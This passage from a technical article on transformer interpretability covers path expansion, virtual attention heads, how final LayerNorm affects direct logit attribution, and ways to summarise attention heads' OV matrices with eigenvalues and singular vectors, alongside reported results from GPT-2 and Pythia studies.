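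The direct path does sometimes have readable content, though. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) read bigrams from OLMo-7B using paths from the embedding to the unembedding that pass through at most one MLP. Early in training, the top pairs were nonsense like "ICUirling". Pairs such as "at least" appeared later, and the top ten stabilized after about 200,000 of the 555,000 training steps.

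### The paths of a two-layer model

With a second attention layer, the current token has more routes to the output, and so does every other token. Take a model with two attention layers, no MLPs and no normalisation, and write $W_{OV}$ for $W_O W_V$. A second-layer head reads the source vector

$$x_j = W_E\, t_j + \sum_{h_1} \sum_{k \le j} A^{h_1}_{jk}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\, t_k$$

which is the token's embedding plus everything the first-layer heads $h_1$ wrote there. Substituting this into the second layer and multiplying by $W_U$ gives three kinds of term:

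$$\begin{aligned}\text{logits}_i =\;& W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{h} \sum_{j} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j \\ &+\; \sum_{h_2, h_1} \sum_{k} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big)_{ik}\, W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\, t_k\end{aligned}$$

Multiplying out the layers of a two-layer model, which Elhage and colleagues call path expansion, gives three groups of terms. The first is the direct path, unchanged. The second has one term for each head in either layer, with the same expanded OV matrix as in a one-layer model. The third has one term for each pair of a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$. With 12 heads in each layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. A third layer of 12 heads would bring the total to 2,197.

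Each pair of heads in the third sum acts like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$, whose rows still sum to 1, and its OV matrix is $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. A head that finds the previous clause could combine with one that finds the subject of a clause to find the subject of the previous clause. This is composition through values, or V-composition, because the first-layer head's output enters through the second head's values.

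The expansion also shows everything that the current token contributes. Heads only attend backwards or to their own position, so a two-step route from position $i$ to itself must stay at $i$ both times. With the attention patterns held fixed, the current token's total contribution is

$$W_U \Big(I + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2}_{ii} W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(I + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1}_{ii} W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big) W_E\, t_i$$

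The direct path is the product of the two identity matrices. A later head can cancel part of this path, as in the three-token example. It can also cancel or amplify what an earlier head wrote at the same position.

The expansion is exact, but it describes only the vectors that heads move. It takes the second-layer patterns $A^{h_2}$ as given and doesn't show how they arise. Those patterns depend on queries and keys that also include the first-layer heads' outputs.

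### Measuring which paths matter

Computing 169 terms separately would be slow, and deeper models have far more. Elhage and colleagues devised a shortcut that measures the contribution of all the terms of a given order at once, where the order is the number of heads on the path. For a two-layer model it takes four runs on the same text:

1. Run the model normally, record the attention patterns and freeze them for all later runs, as in the one-layer thought experiment.
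2. Run it again. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the embedding reaches the unembedding, so the loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it a third time, adding the outputs saved in step 2 instead of the new ones, and save the new ones. The saved outputs come from heads that read only embeddings, so the loss is now that of the direct path plus all the single-head terms.
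4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. These include the two-head products, and the model's original output returns.

The drop in loss from step 2 to step 3 measures the single-head terms, and the drop from step 3 to step 4 measures the virtual heads. Step 1 fixes the attention patterns because zeroing the first layer would otherwise also change where the second layer attends.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the virtual heads had a fairly small effect. Among the single-head terms, those from the second layer mattered most. They had already seen little sign of V-composition between individual pairs of heads, and they measured the virtual heads together to check that many small effects didn't add up to something important. The check also proved useful because they later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads compose. The corrected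 diagram showed more composition than the original, but the bug affected no other figure.

The credit each term receives depends on the order in which the terms are added, because loss is not linear in the logits. If a single head and a virtual head both raise the right token, the single head gets most of the credit because it is added first. The method also gives first-layer heads no credit for their effect on where second-layer heads attend. The most important second-layer heads in this model were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. They can find the right place only because a first-layer head has marked each position with the token before it. Without that first-layer head, the model would lose its induction heads, even though the head's own term in the logits may be unimportant.

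Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, since the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. The algorithm as it stands can't test this in ordinary models because MLPs are nonlinear, so an MLP's output for the sum of two vectors is not the sum of its outputs for each. Chen and colleagues extend path expansion to such models by approximating each nonlinear block around its separate inputs and tracking the remainder. If each attention layer or MLP is a block that a path can pass through or skip, $L$ blocks give $2^L$ paths, or nearly 17 million for the 24 blocks of GPT-2 Small. Better approximations don't generally eliminate the remainder, so its size has to be checked case by case.

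Chen and colleagues also tested some of the paths they had read from OLMo-7B by removing the component involved. One first-layer head had a path on which "for" and "use" together promote "purposes". Removing the head lowered the logit for "purposes" by only 0.0019. They suggest that other components may do the same job, and note that they had looked at only some of the head's paths.

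## How do the final normalisation and the unembedding change what is read off?

After the last layer, most transformers normalise the residual stream once more before the unembedding. The tables so far omit this step, as is common. For example, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, drops normalisation from its equations so that the stream stays a plain sum of components. Leaving it out hides one way the current token changes a head's effect on the logits.

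### What folds into the unembedding

Let $x$ be the final residual vector at some position, with $n$ entries. As before, $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean, $\gamma$ is the gain and $\beta$ is the bias. The final LayerNorm and the unembedding together give

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, \underbrace{W_U\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, C}_{\hat W_U}\, x \;+\; W_U\beta, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert Cx\rVert^2}$$

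The algebra for the final LayerNorm is the same as for the LayerNorm at a head's input, with $W_U$ in place of $W_V$. Folding the gain and centring into $W_U$ gives a new unembedding $\hat W_U$. The bias adds the same logits at every position of every text, so it is not part of any head's contribution.

Leaving out the gain can change which token has the highest logit. Suppose the unembedding is the identity matrix, so each entry of the stream is one token's logit, and a head writes $(2, 1.5, -1.5, -2)$. The first token has the highest logit. With a gain of $(0.5, 1, 1, 1)$, the entries become $(1, 1.5, -1.5, -2)$, and the second token has the highest logit instead. In a model with tied embeddings, the gain also makes $\hat W_U$ differ from $W_E^\top$.

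Centring can be folded into the layers that write to the residual stream without changing the table. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this so that RMSNorm, which takes less computation, can replace LayerNorm without changing the model's function.

The same calculation can give different tables in different versions of the TransformerLens library. Older versions folded and centred the weights by default when loading a model, but TransformerLens 3.0 keeps the raw weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode.

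### One scale for everything at the position

The division by $\sigma(x)$ remains, as it did at a head's input, but the scale now depends on everything that every component has written at the destination. Suppose the stream has four entries, the unembedding is again the identity, and there is no gain or bias. A head writes $(2, -2, 0, 0)$ and the current token's embedding is $(0, 0, 4, -4)$.

| Final residual vector | Scale | Logits after normalisation |
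|---|---|---|
| Head only: $(2, -2, 0, 0)$ | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ | $(1.41, -1.41, 0, 0)$ |
| Head and embedding: $(2, -2, 4, -4)$ | $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ | $(0.63, -0.63, 1.26, -1.26)$ |

The embedding is zero in the head's two entries, so the two vectors are orthogonal. Even so, adding the embedding lowers the first token's logit from 1.41 to 0.63, because it raises the scale that divides the head's output. The first token's probability falls from 0.65 to 0.30. Rescaling alone would lower it to 0.43, and the rest of the fall comes from the logits that the embedding adds through the direct path.

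The final normalisation's scale, like the scale at a head's input, does not change the order of the head's entries. It acts like a temperature, so for the same vector, a larger scale brings the logits closer together and makes the model's predictions less confident.

In trained models the current token probably affects the scale much less than in this example. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) cites earlier observations that the scale varies little between texts. The exceptions are the first token of a text and end-of-text tokens, where the scale tends to be much larger, so a head's output there has less effect on the logits.

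### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributed to the logits in one run of the model. One runs the model on a text, records the final scale, and credits a component that wrote the vector $c$ with

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{\hat W_U\, c}{\sigma(x)}$$

For a head, this is the attention-weighted sum of its source columns, divided by the final scale. The columns here use the actual source vectors from the run, as normalised at the head's input. In the example, the result is $(0.63, -0.63, 0, 0)$ for the head and $(0, 0, 1.26, -1.26)$ for the embedding.

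The method treats the scale as a constant, although it depends on $x$. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that this does not change the result of the computation. Because the recorded scale is the true scale for $x$, the credits and the constant $W_U\beta$ add up exactly to the model's logits.

The assumption starts to matter when someone reads the credit as the difference the component makes. Removing a component would also change the scale. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compare direct logit attribution with the direct effect, which they compute by subtracting $c$ from the final vector, normalising again, and taking the difference in logits:

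$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{\hat W_U\, x}{\sigma(x)} - \frac{\hat W_U\,(x-c)}{\sigma(x-c)}$$

Subtracting one quantity from the other gives the error that comes from freezing the scale:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) - \mathrm{DLA}(c) = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma(x)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(x-c)}\right) \hat W_U\,(x-c)$$

The error is therefore the unscaled logits of all the other components, multiplied by the change in $1/\sigma$. Removing the head in the example lowers the scale from 3.16 to 2.83, so the third token's logit rises from 1.26 to 1.41. The head's direct effect is $(0.63, -0.63, -0.15, 0.15)$, but direct logit attribution gives zero for the last two entries. The error is larger for the embedding, which has a direct effect of −0.78 on the first token but an attribution of zero.

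The two measures can also disagree when a head writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream. If the head wrote $(0, 0, 2, -2)$ instead, the logits would be $(0, 0, 1.41, -1.41)$ with or without the head. Its direct effect would be zero, but its credit for the third token would be 0.47. *Further Comments* suggests that treating the scale as constant is mostly safe but deserves more thought when a circuit makes up a good fraction of the stream's length.

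Some methods leave out the normalisation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores a head by multiplying its output directly by a token's unembedding vector. It treats this as an approximation, arguing that the omitted step is close to a single rescaling at each position in the RMSNorm models it studies. That should be good enough for ranking heads at one position, but scores from different positions are on different scales. Elhage and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing paths through different sets of layers, because each path is scaled by every LayerNorm it passes through.

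### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If the scale were constant, the error would vanish. Heimersheim retrained GPT-2 Small with a fixed average in place of each $\sigma(x)$. Replacing the scale in every LayerNorm at once broke the model beyond repair, even though the scale usually varies little. Replacing them gradually, with fine-tuning in between, worked after about 500 million tokens. The best version reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact.

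Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of text, the resulting models had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version that kept LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate the difference.

They then measured the error of direct logit attribution in three versions of GPT-2 Small. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they computed each attention head's credit and direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average gap between the two by the average size of the direct effect.

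| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

In the original model, the error was about half as large as the effect being measured. The second row shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't help. The zero in the third row follows from the algebra and confirms that the final scale causes the whole discrepancy.

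The 49% error concerns how one logit would change if a head's output were removed from the final vector. It doesn't mean that half the entries in the head's table are wrong. The error formula suggests that the figure is so high because most heads contribute little to any one logit, while all the other components together may contribute a lot. A head that changes the scale even slightly can therefore shift their total by an amount comparable to its own contribution. The test used single logits. For the difference between two logits, the error depends only on the difference between the other components' contributions to them, which may well be smaller than their contribution to a single logit.

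Direct logit attribution is exact in the models without LayerNorm, but these are different models from the originals, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using them as stand-ins. The version with 1.5 billion parameters also failed badly on a few sequences in the unfiltered Pile, which raised its average loss to 130, although its median loss was only 1.09. The title of a later version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, restricts the claim to small models.

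### Only differences between logits matter

A constant added to every logit cancels in the softmax, so a single entry in the table can only be interpreted relative to the rest of its column. A column of $(5, 5, 6)$ has the same effect on the prediction as $(0, 0, 1)$, and favours the third token less than $(0, 0, 3)$ does.

If there are two candidate answers, $a$ and $b$, it makes sense to compare them directly. Writing $\hat u_a$ and $\hat u_b$ for their rows of $\hat W_U$, a component contributes

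$$\frac{(\hat u_a - \hat u_b)\cdot c}{\sigma(x)}$$

to the difference between their logits. This difference equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses direct logit attribution in this form. A component can write a long vector and still contribute nothing, if the vector is orthogonal to $\hat u_a - \hat u_b$.

To read whole columns, one can instead centre the unembedding by subtracting the average of its rows from every row. Each column of the expanded OV matrix then averages zero, and the model's probabilities stay the same. In the three-token table, the column for attending to B changes from $(0, 3, 1)$ to $(-1.33, 1.67, -0.33)$.

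A token with a positive entry in a centred column can still become less likely. The entry is the change in the token's logit relative to the unweighted average over the vocabulary, and most of the vocabulary has almost no chance of coming next. For small changes, a token's probability rises if its logit rises by more than the average change weighted by the current probabilities. A token with an entry of 1 therefore becomes less likely if the head adds 2 to the logit of a token that is already very likely.

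Centring also hides the effects of some components. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but raise or lower all the logits about equally. After centring, direct logit attribution shows almost no effect from them, but they can still change the final scale, and so the model's confidence. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, one neuron at a time. The loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the version without LayerNorm. This is strong evidence that these neurons work through the scale, although their effect had also shrunk in the copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm. The version without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average prediction entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 2.53 instead of 2.86. In principle, an attention head could affect confidence in the same way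 even if its centred table were close to zero.

### Long and short vectors

Each entry in the table is a dot product, so it depends on the lengths of two vectors as well as the angle between them. If $w_t = W_O W_V\, r(t)$ is what the head writes for source token $t$, the entry for output token $s$ is

$$\hat u_s \cdot w_t = \lVert \hat u_s \rVert\, \lVert w_t \rVert \cos\theta$$

Tokens with long unembedding vectors tend to get the largest positive and negative entries in a column, so a token with a short one can rank below them even when the head writes exactly along its direction. Suppose the unembedding vector of "of" has length 1, and the head writes the negative of that vector. The logit of "of" then changes by −1. If another token's unembedding vector has length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that of "of", its logit changes by −1.2, so a ranking by logits lists it as more suppressed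 than "of".

The suppressing head in GPT-2 Small seems to spare function words, whose unembedding vectors are short. McDougall and colleagues tested whether a source token's own entry is among the ten lowest in its column. That ranking depends on the length of the unembedding vectors, which may explain at least part of the exception even if the head handles function words no differently. Comparing cosines instead of logits would help to check this.

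Cosines shouldn't simply replace logits, though, because the model uses the lengths of its unembedding vectors. If the logit of "of" moves less because its unembedding vector is short, the head does have less influence on that logit. Each head normalises its input, so lengths on the source side have to be treated differently. In the first layer of a model without position vectors, normalisation cancels the length of a token's embedding completely, but an unnormalised table still scales the token's column by that length.

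Elhelo and Geva deal with the source side by first finding the tokens on which the head acts most strongly. They rank tokens by $\lVert W_O W_V e_t \rVert / \lVert e_t \rVert$, the length of the head's output relative to the length of the embedding $e_t$, and then read the highest entries in the top-ranked tokens' columns. For heads in GPT-2 XL, the token pairs found this way had almost nothing in common with the largest entries in the whole table, with an average overlap of 0.01, where 1 means identical sets. Embedding length may not be the only reason for the difference, because the largest entries can also come from just a few columns.

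### Which matrix belongs on the left?

The unembedding isn't the only matrix that people multiply by to turn a head's output into token scores.

| Left-hand factor | What the scores measure | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat W_U$, with gain and centring folded in | Effect on the logits, up to one positive scale per position | By default |
| $W_E^\top$ | Resemblance to the tokens' input embeddings | For logits, only if embeddings are tied, and then without the gain |
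| Either one, after applying LayerNorm to the head's output alone | Mostly the direction of the output | For comparing source tokens, but not for effect sizes |
| $\hat W_U / \sigma(x)$, with the scale from a run | Credit for one prediction | For explaining that prediction |

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) use the transposed embedding, which is also the raw unembedding in GPT-2, the model they mainly study. They leave out LayerNorm, arguing that it changes only the magnitude of an update, and report that this works well in practice. The argument holds for the division by $\sigma$ but not for the gain, which can reorder a column. The hand-picked heads they inspected in GPT-2 Medium showed recognisable patterns, such as gender, geography and parts of words. This suggests that a table is still readable without the gain, but an error in the ranking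 of similar tokens would be hard to spot by eye.

With untied embeddings, $W_E^\top$ is the wrong choice for reading logits. Elhage and colleagues warn that, despite its name, the unembedding should not be expected to invert the embedding, because it is used to predict the next token. In Pythia-2.8B, a token's input and output vectors have an average cosine similarity close to zero, so $W_E^\top$ would score a head's output along directions largely unrelated to those that determine the logits. It could still help show whether the output resembles some token's embedding as input to a later component. Dar and colleagues note that BERT and RoBERTa have a nonlinear layer before their output matrix, so multiplying on the left by a single matrix does not give the effect on their logits.

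Elhelo and Geva mention earlier work that applied the final LayerNorm to the head's output before the unembedding. This computes the scale as if the head had written the entire stream, giving 1.41 instead of 0.63 for the first token in the four-entry example. It also divides out the length of each column's vector, so a source token for which the head writes almost nothing can look as important as one for which it writes a lot. Dar and colleagues apply LayerNorm only to complete residual vectors recorded from a run, which is easier to justify because the model itself normalises a complete vector before the unembedding.

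## How can a matrix with billions of entries be summarised?

Once the source vector and the unembedding are settled, a head has a definite table. At four bytes each, its 2.5 billion entries fill 10 gigabytes, and GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. Nobody needs to store it, because the rank limit makes it a product of two thin matrices:

$$M = \underbrace{W_U W_O}_{A}\;\underbrace{W_V W_E}_{B}$$

For a 64-dimensional head, $A$ is 50,000 by 64 and $B$ is 64 by 50,000. Together they hold 6.4 million numbers, or about 26 megabytes.

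### Working with the thin factors

Elhage and colleagues recommend splitting any such product at its narrowest point and leaving it as two factors, $A$ and $B$. Each entry of $M$ is then the dot product of a row of $A$ and a column of $B$, which takes 64 multiplications, and the whole diagonal takes 3.2 million. To find the largest entries, a program can compute $M$ a few thousand columns at a time and keep only the largest entries found so far.

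Eigenvalues look harder, since the usual algorithms are hopeless on a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix. The way round this is to multiply the factors in the other order. Suppose $v$ is an eigenvector of $AB$ with a nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda$, so $ABv = \lambda v$. Multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA\,(Bv) = \lambda\,(Bv)$$

$Bv$ can't be zero, because then $ABv$ would be zero too. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$, and the same argument works in reverse. $BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$ is only 64 by 64. Its eigenvalues include all the nonzero eigenvalues of the full table, and the full table's other 49,936 or more eigenvalues are zero.

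A similar method works for the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. Let $A = Q_A R_A$ and $B^\top = Q_B R_B$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors and each $R$ is 64 by 64. Then $M = Q_A\,(R_A R_B^\top)\,Q_B^\top$. The small middle matrix has the same nonzero singular values as $M$, and multiplying its left singular vectors by $Q_A$ and its right singular vectors by $Q_B$ gives those of $M$.

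### The largest entries

The simplest summary is a list of the largest entries. In their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found many large entries that made sense only alongside the destination token. For example, one head raises the logit of "nes" when it attends to "Israel". This looks like noise unless one knows that the destination token was "K" and that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. They suggest checking a search engine's autocompletions for puzzling combinations.

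Dar and colleagues found readable patterns in lists of the top 50 pairs from GPT-2 Medium. They present only a few hand-picked heads out of 384, so the lists don't indicate how common such patterns are. Elhage and colleagues published the largest entries for several models without selection, which is better evidence, but their models were much simpler.

Fifty pairs are also a tiny sample of 2.5 billion, and the bias towards tokens with long vectors can determine which pairs make the list. Dar and colleagues studied the related problem of whether the top entries of a projected vector represent the rest of it. They had considered projecting with a pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix on the source side, which comes closest to undoing the embedding. In GPT-2 Medium, the top entries this produced represented the full vector poorly, whereas those from the transposed embedding did reasonably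 well. A readable top list can therefore be a poor summary, depending on the matrix used to produce it.

Small entries are no easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair because another head attends to the same token and has the same effect.

### The diagonal

The diagonal of the table shows how attending to each token changes that token's own logit, so copying should show up there. In the one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that most of the diagonal entries were strongly positive. A stricter test ranks each diagonal entry within its column to check whether attending to a token raises that token's logit more than any other. They suggest counting a token as copied if its logit is among the $k$ most increased, to allow for variants that differ in capitalisation or a leading space.

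Normalisation can rescale a column and centring can shift it by a constant, which changes the raw entries but not their ranks. However, ranks don't show the size of the gaps between entries, so a token whose entry is the largest by 0.01 gets the same rank as one whose entry is the largest by 10.

Both versions miss copying where the output token differs from the attended token. The tokeniser in the toy models has a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but splits "Ralph" without one into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". These heads copy the name, but the matrix entry for " Ralph" and "alph" lies off the diagonal. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which no single diagonal entry describes well.

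### The copying score

Eigenvalues can detect some of this broader copying. An eigenvector of the table is a weighted combination of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of the same combination of logits. With a positive eigenvalue, the tokens in the combination reinforce each other. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two groups, such as singular and plural words, where each group raises its own members and lowers the other's. The copying score condenses all the eigenvalues into one number:

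$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the score is always real, and it lies between −1 and 1. The three-token table has eigenvalues 4, 3 and 2, so its score is 1. Reversing the sign of every entry would change the score to −1.

A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in models with freshly initialised weights. In a trained one-layer model, they judged from the eigenvalues that 10 of the 12 heads were copying significantly. Reading the tables directly and applying the diagonal tests gave the same impression.

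They were nevertheless careful about what this establishes. They call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, because such a pattern is improbable by chance, but not proof. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. Here is a table for two tokens that does so:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 2 = 0$, so they are 1 and 2, and the copying score is $3/3 = 1$. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1, because the eigenvectors, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$, are only 11 degrees apart. The first token is a difference between multiples of them, $(1, 0) = 3\,(1,1) - (2,3)$. The head doubles the subtracted part and leaves the other part unchanged, which gives $3\,(1,1) - 2\,(2,3) = (-1, -3)$. Attending to a token couldn't lower its own logit in this way if the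 eigenvectors were perpendicular.

The score misses it because the eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Here $1 + 2 = -1 + 4$. The numerator of the copying score is therefore the sum of the diagonal, and one strongly copied token can outweigh another that the head suppresses. Elhage and colleagues describe positive eigenvalues as "copying on average". This average weights every vocabulary token equally, so a head that copies thousands of rare names while suppressing the few words that make up most of a text can score as a copier.

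The two-token example is weaker than it looks, though, because only differences between logits matter. Attending to the first token lowers its logit by 1 but lowers the other token's by 3, so the first token actually becomes more likely. Centring the columns turns the table into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which copies both tokens. A counterexample that survives centring has rows $(-1, -3)$ and $(1, 3)$. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2, so its copying score is again 1, but attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 1. The ranks pick this up immediately, since the first token comes last in its own column. It makes sense to centre the unembedding before computing the score, and to check the ranks as well.

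A copying score near zero is ambiguous. Suppose a head turns A into B, B into C and C into A, with an entry of 1 in each case. The diagonal entries are all zero, so the trace and the copying score are both zero, as they would be on average for a random matrix. An ideal successor head that maps each day of the week to the next would also score zero.

### Singular vectors read as tokens

Elhage and colleagues expected the right matrix decomposition to be more informative than a list of entries, and later papers have mostly tried the SVD. They usually apply it to $W_O W_V$ instead of the full table:

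$$W_O W_V = \sum_k s_k\, a_k\, b_k^\top$$

The singular values $s_k$ are positive and run from largest to smallest. For each $k$, the head multiplies the source vector's component along $b_k$ by $s_k$ and writes the result along $a_k$. Multiplying $a_k$ by the unembedding and sorting the results gives a list of the tokens that this piece of the head promotes. In papers that use row vectors, the left and right singular vectors swap roles. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), for example, takes its input directions from the left singular vectors when it applies the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

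A head can also be split by pairing each row of $W_V$ with the corresponding column of $W_O$. Dar and colleagues call these pairs subheads, and found that the two halves of a pair tended to project to related tokens. But inserting an invertible matrix $\Gamma$ and its inverse between $W_O$ and $W_V$ changes the pairs without changing the product $W_O W_V$. The SVD avoids this problem because it depends only on the product.

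In the three-token model, the singular values of $W_O W_V$ are 2, 1.5 and 1. The first write direction promotes B and C together, the second promotes A alone, and the third promotes B over C. This description is correct but odd for a head that mainly copies three separate tokens. Attending to B uses the first and third directions equally, and the column $(0, 3, 1)$ is the sum of their effects.

Several things can go wrong with the reading:

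- Flipping the signs of both $a_k$ and $b_k$ changes nothing, so the bottom of a token list matters as much as the top. A source with a negative amount of $b_k$ promotes the tokens at the bottom.
- A copying head and a head with every entry reversed have the same singular values. To distinguish them, one has to compare what each direction reads with what it writes.
- If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions is an equally valid answer. A perfect copier with 3 all along the diagonal has only equal singular values, so the SVD of its table could return any set of perpendicular directions.
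- The directions must be perpendicular and a head can have no more than 64 of them, whether or not the concepts it handles fit that pattern.

The SVD of $W_O W_V$ also generally differs from the SVD of the expanded table, because the embedding and unembedding stretch some directions more than others. Directions that are strong in the residual stream may have little effect on the logits.

Features are the directions in the stream that stand for single concepts. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, singular vectors line up with as many features as the head has dimensions. That work concerns attention scores, however, and so only the QK circuit. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses both circuits. It treats a head as a channel that opens when two tokens match a pair of QK singular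 vectors and the source token also contains a direction that the OV matrix reads strongly.

### Do the singular vectors matter when the model runs?

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) report the most detailed test on OV matrices. They decomposed every head and MLP of GPT-2 Small into singular directions, including the biases as an extra input, which raises the rank of each OV matrix to 65. In one task, the model completed sentences like "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". They gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions while switching off as many directions as possible. They switched off a direction by replacing its input with activations from an altered prompt that had a different answer.

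Leaving on only about 3% of the directions lowered the model's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.75. Choosing directions by the size of their singular values reproduced the model's predictions much less well. The top direction of head 7 in layer 11 shows why. It has a singular value of 22.07, and its token list begins "herself", "Her", "her". Its mask was almost exactly zero, although anyone reading the weights alone would pick it as the model's mechanism for "she". The average activation was 0.774 in "she" prompts and 0.755 in "he" prompts, so the head promotes feminine words about equally in both.

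This direction's activation multiplied by its singular value differs by only 0.42 between the two kinds of prompt. The difference is about 8.5 for the top direction of head 9 in layer 10, whose token list also includes feminine pronouns but whose singular value is 9.15 and whose mask was 1. The singular value and token list describe what a direction could do, but whether it helps to choose between answers depends on its activation on real prompts.

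The sign of the activation matters here too. The tokens listed for one direction in layer 9 are "His", "his" and "He". Its average activation was 0.115 in "he" prompts and −0.453 in "she" prompts, so it mainly suppresses masculine pronouns when the subject is a woman.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested whether the gendered directions cause the model's choice of pronoun. They replaced each direction's activation with its average from prompts of the other gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They repeated the test with the change multiplied by various factors. The logit differences below are the correct pronoun's logit minus the opposite pronoun's, and each percentage is the share of the model's original "he" or "she" predictions that flipped to the other pronoun.

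| Multiplier | "he" prompts: difference | Flipped to "she" | "she" prompts: difference | Flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

They conclude that the directions control the prediction, but the complete reversals required changes several times larger than any the model would normally make. A large enough push from masculine towards feminine tokens would flip the answer even if the model didn't normally use that direction. The swap without multiplication is the fairer test, and it mostly failed on "she" prompts.

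Part of that failure may be an artefact. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 lowers the difference by 2.72 in "he" prompts and 2.74 in "she" prompts, so the directions seem equally strong in both. Extending each line back to a multiplier of 0, where nothing should change, gives 1.62 and 3.75 instead of 2.53 and 2.84. Both are off by 0.91 in favour of "she", as if the procedure had added a constant, perhaps through a bias. If so, the swap itself shifts the logits by about 2.7. Turning a typical "he" prompt into a typical "she" prompt would take a shift of 5.4, so the selected directions would account for about half the gap through their direct effect on the output.

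Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match the model's real subroutines, and that they tested only GPT-2 Small.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, compared singular vectors with measured behaviour in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. In each prompt, they stated a falsehood and then asked for the fact, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". For each head, they measured how much it favoured the falsehood or the fact when the answer was a place, a language or an organisation. They then read the tokens in its OV singular vectors to see whether the topics matched.

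The results were mixed. Head 18 in layer 20 has tokens that clearly concern places and languages, and it supports the fact for those but not for organisations. Head 7 in layer 21 mainly affects organisations, but its tokens concern food, clothing and hobbies. The tokens for the head that most favours the falsehood overall, in layer 15, are almost all grammatical words. That would make sense if the head copies whatever it attends to, but this isn't apparent from the list. A head in layer 24 has easily readable geographical tokens, but it favours the falsehood when the answer is a place and the fact when it is a language, so even a correct topic wasn't enough to predict the direction of its effect. Campregher and colleagues matched topics by eye on a handful of heads, so it is hard to say how often a readable list is a reliable guide to a head's effect.

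### Projecting tokens onto a head's subspace

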